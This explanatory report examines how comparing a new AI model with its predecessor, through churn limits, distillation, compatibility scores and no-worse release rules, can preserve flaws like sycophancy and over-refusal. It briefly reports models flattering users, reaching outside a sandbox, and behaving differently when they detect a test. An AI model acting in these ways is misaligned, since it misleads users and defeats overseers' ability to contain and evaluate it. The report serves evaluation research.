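# How testing a new AI model against its predecessor can preserve the predecessor's flaws

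## What it means to test a model against its predecessor

A large language model is a program trained on text to produce text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that has had substantial further training. The companies that run these assistants replace the underlying model every few months. OpenAI made five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Each time, the company has to decide whether the new model is fit for release, and the model already in service is the obvious choice for comparison. Users know it, the company has months of data on it, and software that relies on the format of its replies may break if that format changes. This report calls the model in service the predecessor and the one waiting for release the candidate.

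The predecessor has flaws, and the two that matter most here are sycophancy and over-refusal. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's own rules allow, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A candidate that has stopped doing these things will differ from the predecessor on exactly the prompts where the predecessor went wrong. How the developer built the test determines whether that difference counts for or against the candidate.

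### From training to release

After withdrawing a faulty version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI described its update process in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The process starts with a pre-trained base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with ideal replies so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. People write some of the ideal replies, and existing models write the rest.

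In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and the developer rates them using reward signals, which can be any source of ratings. Each adjustment to the model makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because a strong signal can override a weak one. OpenAI also tests many small changes to the process separately and then merges them, so the finished candidate may behave in ways that none of the separate tests revealed.

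The developer then reviews the candidate. In offline evaluations, it runs the candidate on fixed sets of prompts, away from live users, and scores its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts also spend time talking with the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release. In 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Finally, the developer runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate while the rest keep the predecessor, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

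The A/B test needs the predecessor as a control group, without which the ratings would mean little. Expert testers also compare the two models, though more loosely, because people who have used one model for months first notice what has changed in the next. OpenAI reported that before the April 2025 release, some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which no launch test tracked.

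### Predecessor-relative and absolute tests

A predecessor-relative test scores the candidate by comparing its behavior with the predecessor's. An absolute test scores behavior against a standard set independently of the predecessor, such as an answer key, a written rule or the judgment of an expert who has not seen the predecessor's reply.

Suppose a user wants to leave a steady job and open a soup bar. The rent is $6,000 a month, each bowl brings in $5 after ingredients, and the user expects to sell 15 bowls a day. The predecessor calls the plan inspired, praises the user's courage and suggests names for the shop. The candidate calculates that 15 bowls a day would bring in about $2,250 a month, leaving the shop $3,750 short before wages, and that the shop would have to sell 40 bowls a day to cover the rent alone. It advises the user to keep the job until the shop can be expected to cover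 its costs.

An absolute test might check whether the reply points out that expected sales do not cover the rent. The candidate passes and the predecessor fails. If a grader instead checks whether the candidate's reply reaches the same overall verdict as the predecessor's, the candidate fails because it correctly disagrees. A side-by-side vote among users could go either way, and people who are thinking of opening their own soup bar may well vote for the praise. If an accountant picks the sounder of the two replies, the candidate wins.

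The last three of these tests all compare the new model with its predecessor, but only the check for agreement is certain to penalize the correction. Comparing two models is therefore harmless in itself, but it causes problems when the test rewards similarity to the predecessor or when the judges share the predecessor's weakness.

Absolute tests also have a gap, because they can miss a decline from one model to the next. Suppose a developer requires a model to answer 95% of medical questions correctly. A predecessor that scores 99% and a candidate that scores 96% both pass, and only a comparison shows that the candidate gives four times as many wrong answers. Much of what people value in an assistant, such as warmth or clarity, has no answer key, and it is easier to judge which of two replies is clearer than to rate the clarity of one.

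In practice, developers both compare a model with its predecessor and judge it against a standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that Claude Opus 5 behaved in line with the earlier Opus 4.8 in longer conversations involving harmful requests. It added in the same sentence that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a dangerous activity less dangerous. Only the second remark applies a standard, and a model could match its predecessor perfectly while both fell short of it.

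### How the choice of comparison changes the verdict

Even with an absolute test, the conclusion can depend on which older model the new one is compared with. Anthropic tested several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside. It counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

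Three accurate comparisons give different impressions of Mythos 5.2. It looks much better than Mythos 5, with a rate more than twelve times lower. It looks about the same as Opus 5.5, since the gap of 0.2 percentage points amounts to two scenarios in a thousand, and chance alone would often produce as much in a test of that size. Against a rule that a model should never reach outside its sandbox, it still fails about once in 32 scenarios.

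None of the three figures is for Mythos 5.1, the version directly before Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies a release, is dated September 1 for Mythos 5.1. The figures therefore show how much the Mythos line has changed since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, but not how much of that change came between 5.1 and 5.2.

This kind of comparison cannot make a correction look like a fault, though. Anthropic counted a specific bad act, so a lower number is better whichever older model is used for comparison. The soup-bar problem arises only when the predecessor's behavior is itself the standard.

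Comparing scores across versions also assumes that each version treats the test the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures on how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold for this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, some of an apparent improvement may come from better detection. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this awareness's effect on behavior. The transcripts come from a different exercise than the sandbox scenarios, so they can't be used to correct the 3.1% figure, but they are a reason to treat small differences between versions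 with care.

Small differences can also add up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on a blog, describes Anthropic's risk decisions as judgments at the margin, in which the new model is moderately more capable than the old one, the numbers rise, and Anthropic decides whether they cross a new threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers most of these decisions good but doubts that, on biological risks, the method would give warning of a sudden jump. It may also fail to give warning of flaws. If a developer lets each candidate flatter users one percentage point more often than its predecessor, ten releases can add ten points without any model failing a test.

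### Regression, entrenchment and their look-alikes

A regression occurs when the candidate does worse than the predecessor according to an independent label, a judgment of the right behavior that was not derived from the predecessor. Software engineers often use a simpler rule, rerunning old inputs and flagging any output that has changed. This makes sense when the old output was correct, but a chat model's old output can be wrong, as in the soup bar example, where the reply changed and improved. It therefore helps to separate churn, the share of prompts on which two versions behave differently, from negative flips, where a right reply becomes a wrong one.

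Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses "regression" in the stricter sense of a change for the worse. It records an improvement over Opus 5 in multi-turn tests on biological weapons, and a regression in those on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A developer that looked only for change would have flagged all three.

Entrenchment is harder to establish, because its definition involves something that did not happen. A flaw is entrenched when it persists at a higher rate than it would have if the developer had not used the predecessor as a standard or a source. In symbols:

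*entrenchment = r(with predecessor) − r(without predecessor)*

Here *r* is the rate of the flaw in the candidate, and everything else about the training and the release decision stays the same. Suppose the predecessor praises 30 of every 100 bad plans. A candidate trained to stay close to it praises 24, and an otherwise identical candidate trained without that constraint would have praised 10. The flaw has shrunk by six points, but entrenchment still accounts for 14 of the remaining 24. If the unconstrained candidate had also praised 24, entrenchment would be zero, however similar the two generations looked. Measuring entrenchment directly requires a second training run without the predecessor, so a system card that only compares the two releases is not enough.

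Without that second run, it is easy to mistake other things for entrenchment, especially a flaw that two models share because they learned from the same human data. If the people who rate replies prefer agreeable ones, both models will learn to agree, and the candidate would flatter users even if the developer had deleted the predecessor before starting. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable replies. The remedy for such a flaw is better feedback, and dropping the comparison with the predecessor would not help.

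A flaw that grows between versions calls for a different response. If the predecessor praises 10 of 100 bad plans and the new model praises 25, testing against the predecessor may have preserved some of the original 10, but the other 15 need another explanation, such as a new reward signal. In this case the predecessor is the better model, and limiting how far the new model could depart from it might have reduced the increase. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the one before, so OpenAI restored the earlier version.

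Comparing a model with its predecessor is most useful when a flaw is entirely new. The predecessor handled every affected case properly, so a check for changed behavior has a good chance of finding the flaw.

### Three practices and the evidence that developers use them

Three practices could produce entrenchment:

- A behavioral continuity target is a limit, stated in a release rule or built into training, on how far the candidate may depart from the predecessor.
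- Distillation from a predecessor means training the candidate, called the student, to imitate the older model, called the teacher, through the teacher's text or its output probabilities.
- An anchored rubric is a grading guide whose criteria or score levels come from an earlier model's replies.

Of these, distillation has the clearest support in what developers have published, though that support is limited. OpenAI says that existing models write some of the ideal replies used in fine-tuning, but it does not say which models or what share of the replies. The replies could come from the predecessor, a larger unreleased model, or a model built to write them, and the risk of passing on the predecessor's flaws differs in each case.

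OpenAI comes closest to describing a continuity target when it says that hands-on testing should count for more in judging "model behavior and consistency", since so many people depend on the models. This shows concern for steadiness but sets no limit on change, and it may refer to steadiness within one model as much as across versions. OpenAI does not explain how it writes the grading guides for its offline evaluations, so its account provides no evidence on anchored rubrics. Because an article about one failed update has little reason to discuss either practice, the omission is not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else avoids them.

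There is also no sign that developers score candidates only by how much they differ from their predecessors. OpenAI's reward signals include correctness and safety, and Anthropic advertises large changes from earlier models as progress. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than past ones. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec reports that in early testing those safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

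A test that rewarded closeness to Fable 5.1 would have counted much of that drop as a defect. Anthropic calls it an improvement and says the safeguards are as robust as before. The first claim depends on the second, because fewer blocks are better only if Anthropic's rules allow the requests that now get through.

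## Measures of change between versions and how they count shared mistakes

A developer who wants to reward a candidate for staying close to its predecessor needs a way to measure closeness. Researchers have proposed several measures, mostly for classifiers, which are models that pick one answer from a fixed list. The measures differ in whether they use the correct answer and in how they treat shared errors, which are prompts that both versions get wrong.

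### Churn

In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, gave a formula for churn:

*churn = prompts on which the two versions answer differently ÷ all prompts*

The formula for churn doesn't include the right answer, so a developer can run both versions on a billion unlabeled examples and count the disagreements without paying anyone to judge the answers. For the same reason, a correction raises churn exactly as much as a new mistake does.

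Cormier and colleagues wanted to reduce what they call unnecessary churn, the gains and losses that cancel out, without preventing corrections. Suppose an old classifier is right on 90% of cases and a new one on 91%. At best, the new one keeps every correct answer and fixes a tenth of the old mistakes, for a churn of 1%. At worst, it fixes all the old mistakes (10% of cases) and makes new ones on another 9%, for a churn of 19%. The accuracy gain is the same, but in the worst case nearly half of the changes users see are for the worse, and the developer has to check far more changes to be confident that the new version is better.

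When only two answers are possible, every disagreement is either a positive flip (from wrong to right) or a negative flip (from right to wrong). Accuracy rises by the positive flips minus the negative ones, so

*churn = accuracy gain + 2 × negative flips*

with each quantity taken as a share of all prompts. The two cases above come out as 1% + 0% and 1% + 18%. Churn can therefore never be smaller than the accuracy gain, and this still holds when there are more than two answers. A developer that caps churn at 5% has also capped improvement at five points. If the predecessor is right on 80% of prompts, no candidate that is right on more than 85% can pass. Cormier and colleagues avoid this in their own training method, which pulls the new classifier toward the old one's answers only where those answers were right.

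### Negative flips and compatibility scores

The negative flip rate counts only the changes for the worse:

*negative flip rate = prompts the predecessor got right and the candidate gets wrong ÷ all prompts*

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, used this rate to study updates to BERT, an early language model from Google, on text classification tasks. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random starting point, produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of examples across four tasks. Moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy on a question-matching task by 0.35 points but produced negative flips on 2.8% of examples, about eight times the gain.

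Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed two scores that developers should report together:

*backward trust compatibility = prompts both versions get right ÷ prompts the predecessor got right*

*backward error compatibility = prompts both versions get wrong ÷ prompts the candidate gets wrong*

Trust compatibility is the share of prompts the predecessor got right that the new model also gets right. Subtracting it from 100% gives the negative flips as a share of the prompts the predecessor got right, instead of all prompts. These two shares can differ greatly when the predecessor is weak, because it got few prompts right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Apple, reports an update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small language models, on grade-school mathematics.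 Phi 1 solved 3.41% of the problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.02%. Negative flips came to 2.01% of all problems, but 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

Error compatibility is the chance that a mistake by the candidate is one its predecessor also made. Srivastava and colleagues added it because a nearly perfect candidate will have high trust compatibility even if all its remaining mistakes are new, and the software around it may have safeguards only against the old ones. To see how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, they trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data and repeated this 25 times. Trust compatibility averaged 94.5% and error compatibility 78.3%, so more than a fifth of the second model's errors were new although neither model was better. A perfect score therefore requires the two versions to be more alike than two runs of the same training would make them.

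Echterhoff and colleagues go further and count some changes between two wrong answers:

*extended flip rate = prompts the candidate gets wrong with a different answer from the predecessor's ÷ all prompts*

This rate includes every negative flip, plus the prompts that both versions get wrong in different ways. If the candidate repeats the predecessor's mistake exactly, the prompt adds nothing to the rate. In *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) define total compatibility as the share of prompts that both versions get right plus the share that both get wrong, so a mistake that survives an update raises the score as much as a correct answer that survives.

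### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each asking whether a business plan is sound. An accountant who has not seen the predecessor's replies labels each plan sound or unsound. The predecessor is wrong on 200 of them, mostly because it approves unsound plans.

Candidate A fixes 150 of the predecessor's 200 errors but gets 20 prompts wrong that the predecessor got right. It is wrong on 70 prompts, of which 50 are shared errors and 20 are new. Candidate B copies the predecessor's answer on every prompt. Candidate C fixes none of the errors and gets 20 prompts wrong that the predecessor got right.

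| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 80% | 78% |
| Churn | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Negative flip rate | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Backward error compatibility | 71.4% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Extended flip rate | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Total compatibility | 83% | 100% | 98% |

Candidate B has a perfect score on every measure of continuity, even though it is wrong about one plan in five. Candidate A is by far the best of the three but comes last, or ties for last, on all of those measures.

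The measures penalize A for different things, however. Its 17% churn consists of 150 corrections and 20 new errors, so corrections account for nearly nine tenths of the penalty. Its negative flip rate counts only the 20 new errors, and would still be 2% if A had fixed all 200 old ones. Because corrections do not affect this rate, A and C tie, and a developer that chose the candidate with the fewest negative flips would release the copy. The rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

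Error compatibility gives odder results. A and C each introduce 20 new errors, but C scores 90.9% (200 of 220) and A scores 71.4% (50 of 70). A scores lower because it fixed 150 old errors, which makes the new ones a larger share of those that remain. If A fixed the other 50 too, its score would fall to zero because all its remaining errors would be new, even though its accuracy would be 98%. Srivastava and colleagues meant the score as a warning about unfamiliar errors, and it works as one, but a developer that set a minimum score would be requiring any candidate with new errors to keep some old ones.

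The figures in the table also depend on where the labels come from. If the developer saves money by using the predecessor's answers as the answer key, the predecessor scores 100% by construction and every disagreement counts as a negative flip. A's negative flip rate then rises from 2% to 17%, and its trust compatibility drops to 83%. The negative flip rate avoids penalizing corrections only when the labels are independent of the predecessor's answers. Otherwise, it is the same as churn.

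Two wrong replies in a conversation are rarely the same, as they must be when the answer is yes or no. In the soup bar case, the predecessor calls the plan inspired. A candidate might reply that the plan carries some risk but is worth trying, which is still bad advice but less bad. The extended flip rate would penalize that partial improvement as much as a new error, but would not penalize repeating the original praise. Echterhoff and colleagues offer a better measure for open-ended text, which scores each version's reply by its similarity to a reference answer and records whether the score rose or fell. The milder reply would then probably count as a gain, provided the reference didn't come from the predecessor.

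### Why new errors are costly

The case for continuity is strong. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a finance department that scans receipts with text-reading software and keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. An update makes the software more accurate overall, but the new version sometimes reads zeros as letters. A receipt from "G00gle llc." then appears to come from Google and no longer matches the list, so the department, believing its software has improved, pays a fraudulent claim.

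People adapt to a model in a similar way. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to people when the model they use changes. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to play a game in which an AI called Marvin recommends whether to mark an object as defective. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so workers couldn't become experts on the objects, but they could learn where Marvin made mistakes, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

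In each round, the worker either accepted Marvin's recommendation or pressed a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would, on average, gain 32 cents and lose 32 cents every ten rounds. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

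The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the type of object on which Marvin failed stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, which shrank Marvin's failures to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. The last group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the teams' results. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin until they relearned when to trust the new one.

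Because of how workers were paid, an update that made Marvin five points more accurate could still lower their earnings. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the original Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. If the update introduced errors on 5% of all objects, all among those where the worker had learned to trust Marvin, and the worker kept trusting it, average earnings would fall to 2.2 cents. The researchers chose the steep penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes decisions, and the harm would be smaller with a lighter penalty.

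Incompatible updates are also common in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance improved every time, but the updated classifiers kept between 40% and 76% of the first versions' correct answers. The lowest figure came from a model predicting deaths in hospital, where doctors could easily have come to rely on the answers that changed.

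This is good evidence for limiting negative flips, but it does not support limiting churn. The compatible update also changed Marvin's answers by correcting some of them, and the teams benefited. The other group did worse because the AI had begun to fail where they trusted it. The experiment provides no evidence that keeping Marvin's old mistakes would have helped its partners.

### Whether users learn to cope with familiar mistakes

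Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in keeping old mistakes. They argue that a user "may have developed coping strategies" for the cases a model gets wrong, so if the new model also gets them wrong, it is better for it to make the same mistakes. They give this as a reason for their measure but did not test it on users.

The argument is plausible for mistakes that users can see. Someone who knows that an assistant is bad at counting words will count them by hand. If the next version counts correctly but starts inventing page numbers, counting by hand no longer helps, and they may not notice the new problem for a while.

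Users can work around sycophancy only if they notice it, which is harder than noticing the mistakes in the Marvin experiment. Workers there learned after every round whether they had been right to trust the AI. The person planning a soup bar finds out a year later, if at all, and by then a failure could have many other causes. Flattery is also pleasant, and OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies, which suggests that many people mistake flattery for good service. Users who believe the praise have no strategy for coping with it that an update could disrupt.

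The argument has some force for the users who know that their assistant praises everything and discount what it tells them. If the next version left out its objections instead of gushing, these users might mistake its calmer tone for honesty and be misled, even though it flattered them no more than the last version did. But even they would be better off with a model that raised its objections.

Over-refusal is easy to notice because the user gets no answer. Users work around it by rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere. When a later version answers the first time, users no longer need these workarounds, and nobody is harmed when they stop using them.

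The coping argument can justify preferring one wrong reply to another, but not a wrong reply to a right one. Echterhoff and colleagues would agree, since they ask for consistency only where the new model cannot give a better answer. Their training method follows the same idea. It takes a new model already adapted to a task and trains it further, piece by piece, pulling it toward the old version's output wherever the model's current prediction is wrong and toward the new version's output wherever it is right. If the old version was also wrong, this training pulls the model toward the old mistake.

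On most of their tests, this did no harm. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two open models from Meta, the method cut negative flips on a multiple-choice test of language understanding from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the final model combined knowledge from the two versions. The result was worse when the predecessor was very weak. Pulling Phi 1.5 toward Phi 1 lowered the share of mathematics problems it solved from 30.0% to 27.0% and barely changed the number of negative flips.

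These tasks have an answer key or a reference text that can be used during training to identify the model's errors. There is often nothing comparable for sycophancy. Echterhoff and colleagues list the transfer of the old model's biases as a possible risk of their method but say they did not explore it, so their accuracy gains are not evidence that a flaw like sycophancy would fade.

### The argument for entrenchment, premise by premise

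A measure of continuity does not preserve a flaw merely by existing. The argument that it will do so needs four premises:

1. The measure takes no account of which version is right.
2. The predecessor has the flaw on the prompts in the test.
3. The measure affects training or the release decision.
4. No stronger signal opposes the flaw.

If all four are true, a candidate that corrects the flaw loses more on continuity than it gains elsewhere, so the developer's process will favor a candidate that keeps the flaw.

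Churn measures change between versions without regard to which version is right, but most of the alternatives take correctness into account. Negative flips and trust compatibility both require a known right answer, and researchers developed them because they cared about new errors rather than all changes. Bansal and colleagues tried training a model to imitate all of its predecessor's outputs but rejected the approach, partly because it copies mistakes as well as successes. Measures that require right answers are practical where labels are cheap, as they are for arithmetic. Open-ended advice is expensive to label, so it is tempting to use churn, which needs no labels, or to treat the predecessor's replies as the right answers.

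Whether the predecessor shows the flaw on the test prompts depends on who picked them. Xie and colleagues suggest that a developer might collect critical use cases for checking updates. If someone has confirmed that the predecessor handles each case well, holding the candidate to the old behavior protects users. But people can only screen out the flaws they are looking for. None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy before April 2025, and a collection assembled at the time could easily have included flattering replies that everyone thought were fine.

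Even a rare flaw can be hard to correct within a churn limit, because random changes from retraining also count toward it. When Xie and colleagues retrained BERT on the question-matching task with only a new random seed, negative flips were 2.3% and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which implies positive flips of about 2.1% and total churn of 4.4%. Under a 5% limit, a new version trained in the same way would have about half a point left for deliberate improvement. If the predecessor flattered users on 2% of test prompts, a similar amount of random change would leave too little room to correct them all. The developer could make more room by suppressing the random changes, but it would need a way to tell them from the corrections.

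The premise that the measure affects training or release is the hardest to establish from outside. Developers can also use churn to find examples to review. Cormier and colleagues describe engineers who run two versions on a huge set of examples, collect the disagreements and have people label them. Used this way, churn helps the developer find the corrections, and a high number only means more reading. There is little public evidence that chat developers enforce a numerical limit on change. Even without a limit, a release team that has to explain why 17% of replies have changed might decide that a smaller update would be less trouble, but that is speculation.

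One objection to the last premise is that developers train and test for many things besides continuity. In the Llama experiment, an answer key worked against the old mistakes, and accuracy rose even as the model stayed closer to its predecessor. A chat developer's signals for correctness and safety could work against many flaws in the same way. They are weakest against sycophancy, because user approval, one of the usual signals, may encourage it.

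If nothing in the training opposed flattery, entrenchment would be zero, because the candidate would probably flatter users with or without the comparison. The argument therefore applies only when a training signal would reduce the flaw if left alone but is too weak to overcome the pull toward the old behavior. A small set of expert ratings that mark down flattery might be such a signal. Developers with such a signal have the most to gain from removing the continuity measure, or from restricting it to prompts where an independent judge has approved the old reply.

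### The "no worse than the last model" rule

A common-sense release rule compares rates instead of individual replies:

*release if the candidate's flaw rate ≤ the predecessor's flaw rate + a tolerance*

This rule never counts a correction as a fault. If the predecessor approves 30 of every 100 bad plans, a candidate that approves 10 passes. But a candidate that approves 30 also passes, as does every later model that still approves 30, because the rule treats the predecessor's error rate as acceptable. Whether this entrenches the flaw depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. The rule entrenches it if the developer would have set a limit of 15, but does no harm if the developer would have had no test for flattery.

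A rule against regressions needs a tolerance because measurement noise would otherwise make it block good models by chance. But each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a tolerance of one percentage point can let a flaw's rate rise from 30% to 40% over ten releases.

Either of two small changes prevents this. The developer can compare each candidate with the best earlier model instead of the latest, so that once a version lowers the rate to 10%, no later version may exceed 11%. Or it can keep comparing with the latest model and add a fixed ceiling on the rate, which has the advantage of requiring someone to state what rate is acceptable.

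Companies also compare models when assessing much more serious risks, sometimes using another company's model as the baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research center GovAI, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicate that these companies consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models. GovAI considers comparison with a baseline often appropriate because it shows how much a new model increases risk. But it has the same weakness as the release rule, because a model that is only slightly riskier than a dangerous baseline is still dangerous.

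### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's guidance for AI companies includes a comparison of this kind. This guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks and requires every signatory to assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

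Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, shows how the comparison works. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk, and it then has fewer obligations. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
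- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet its own conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, although the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to materially raise the risk, and no other reason to think it has risen. The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in its measurements and gaps in its knowledge.

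A company that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluation the Code otherwise requires for that risk, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies on every risk the company has identified, the company also does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company need not publish a summary of its safety framework and report. In return, the company must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria.

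This resembles a no-worse rule, but the comparison determines only how much scrutiny a model gets. A model that fails the comparison can still go on sale after the full process. Companies must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as levels of dangerous ability, so a fixed standard still applies. The new model must score no higher than the old one on general ability, so a typical flagship successor will not qualify. The provision suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model much better.

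The clause on models that were already on the market comes closest to accepting an old flaw as the baseline. Such a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds for concern. If a problem emerges and the model loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. This correction is useful, but it starts only when someone finds the problem, and the exemptions remove some of the outside testing that might have found it in the newer model.

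Gradual drift is less of a danger under the Code than under a simple rule that tolerates small changes, because a newer model can serve as a reference only after completing the full assessment. On a strict reading, a model that was exempted from parts of the assessment does not qualify. Minor increases in ability could in principle add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. The Code does not explicitly rule this out, but the AI Office could do so by confirming the strict reading.

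This has little bearing on everyday sycophancy. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An assistant that praises a soup bar that is bound to fail is unlikely to meet that definition, so its developer can still choose the baseline.

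## What happens when training limits departure from the old model

A release rule can only accept or reject a finished model. If developers instead limit departure from the old model during training, the limit affects what the new model learns, and in simple cases they can calculate how much of a flaw will survive.

### The best model under a churn limit

In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) worked out the best possible classifier under a fixed limit on churn. Counting disagreements is awkward during training, so they used a smoother measure, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to each answer and averages the result over all prompts. One way to make the comparison is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

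Call the ideal probabilities *p*, the predecessor's *g* and the new model's *h*. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, which is smallest when *h* equals *p*. A churn limit adds a price, μ, for distance from *g*, so training minimizes

*loss + μ × churn*

with μ just high enough to keep churn within the limit. Both terms penalize a mismatch between *h* and a target in the same way, so the sum is smallest when *h* equals a weighted average of the two targets:

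*h = λp + (1 − λ)g, where λ = 1 ÷ (1 + μ)*

λ is the share of the gap between the predecessor and the ideal that the new model closes. At λ = 1 the limit has no effect, and at λ = 0 the new model is a copy of its predecessor.

Suppose the predecessor flatters users 80% of the time when they present a bad business plan, and the best model that the training data could produce would do so 10% of the time. With λ = 0.3, the new model's rate is

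*0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%*

Without the limit it would have been 10%, so entrenchment accounts for 49 of the 59 points.

A developer can get the same result without measuring churn. Jiang and colleagues show that *h* is also the best model when the training labels blend the correct answer, with weight λ, and the predecessor's probabilities, with weight 1 − λ. This is distillation with the predecessor as teacher. A developer who mixes in the predecessor's outputs only because they are cheap therefore also limits churn, perhaps unintentionally.

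The size of λ depends on how far the predecessor was from the ideal. Under KL divergence, Jiang and colleagues prove that

*λ ≤ √(2 × churn limit ÷ average squared distance between p and g)*

so a larger gap means that the new model can close a smaller share of it. In the example, going from 80% to 59% uses a KL divergence of 0.10. The same limit does much less to protect milder flaws:

| Predecessor's flattery rate | New model's rate | Share of the gap to 10% closed |
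|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 30% |
| 50% | 29% | 53% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% |

The rate falls by 21 points in each of the first two rows because the limit allows about the same movement in both. A 21-point fall closes more than half of a 40-point gap but less than a third of a 70-point gap. The mildest flaw disappears because correcting it takes less movement than the limit allows.

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, though. If only one prompt in 100 concerned a bad plan, and the predecessor was already ideal on the other 99, correcting the flattery completely would use about 0.014 of the 0.10. But if a developer wants many improvements from one update, those improvements all share a single λ, so a big improvement in coding leaves less room to correct flattery.

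These rates also assume that the model picks replies in proportion to their probabilities, as chat assistants roughly do. A classifier that always gives its most probable answer would flatter every time, whether the probability of flattery was 80% or 59%, and would stop only when a later version brought that probability below 50%.

### How the flaw changes over several releases

The long-run result depends on which model the developer uses as the standard for each release.

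| Training method | First new model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie each model to the one before, λ = 0.3 | 59% | 44% | 34% |
| Tie every model to the original predecessor, λ = 0.3 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
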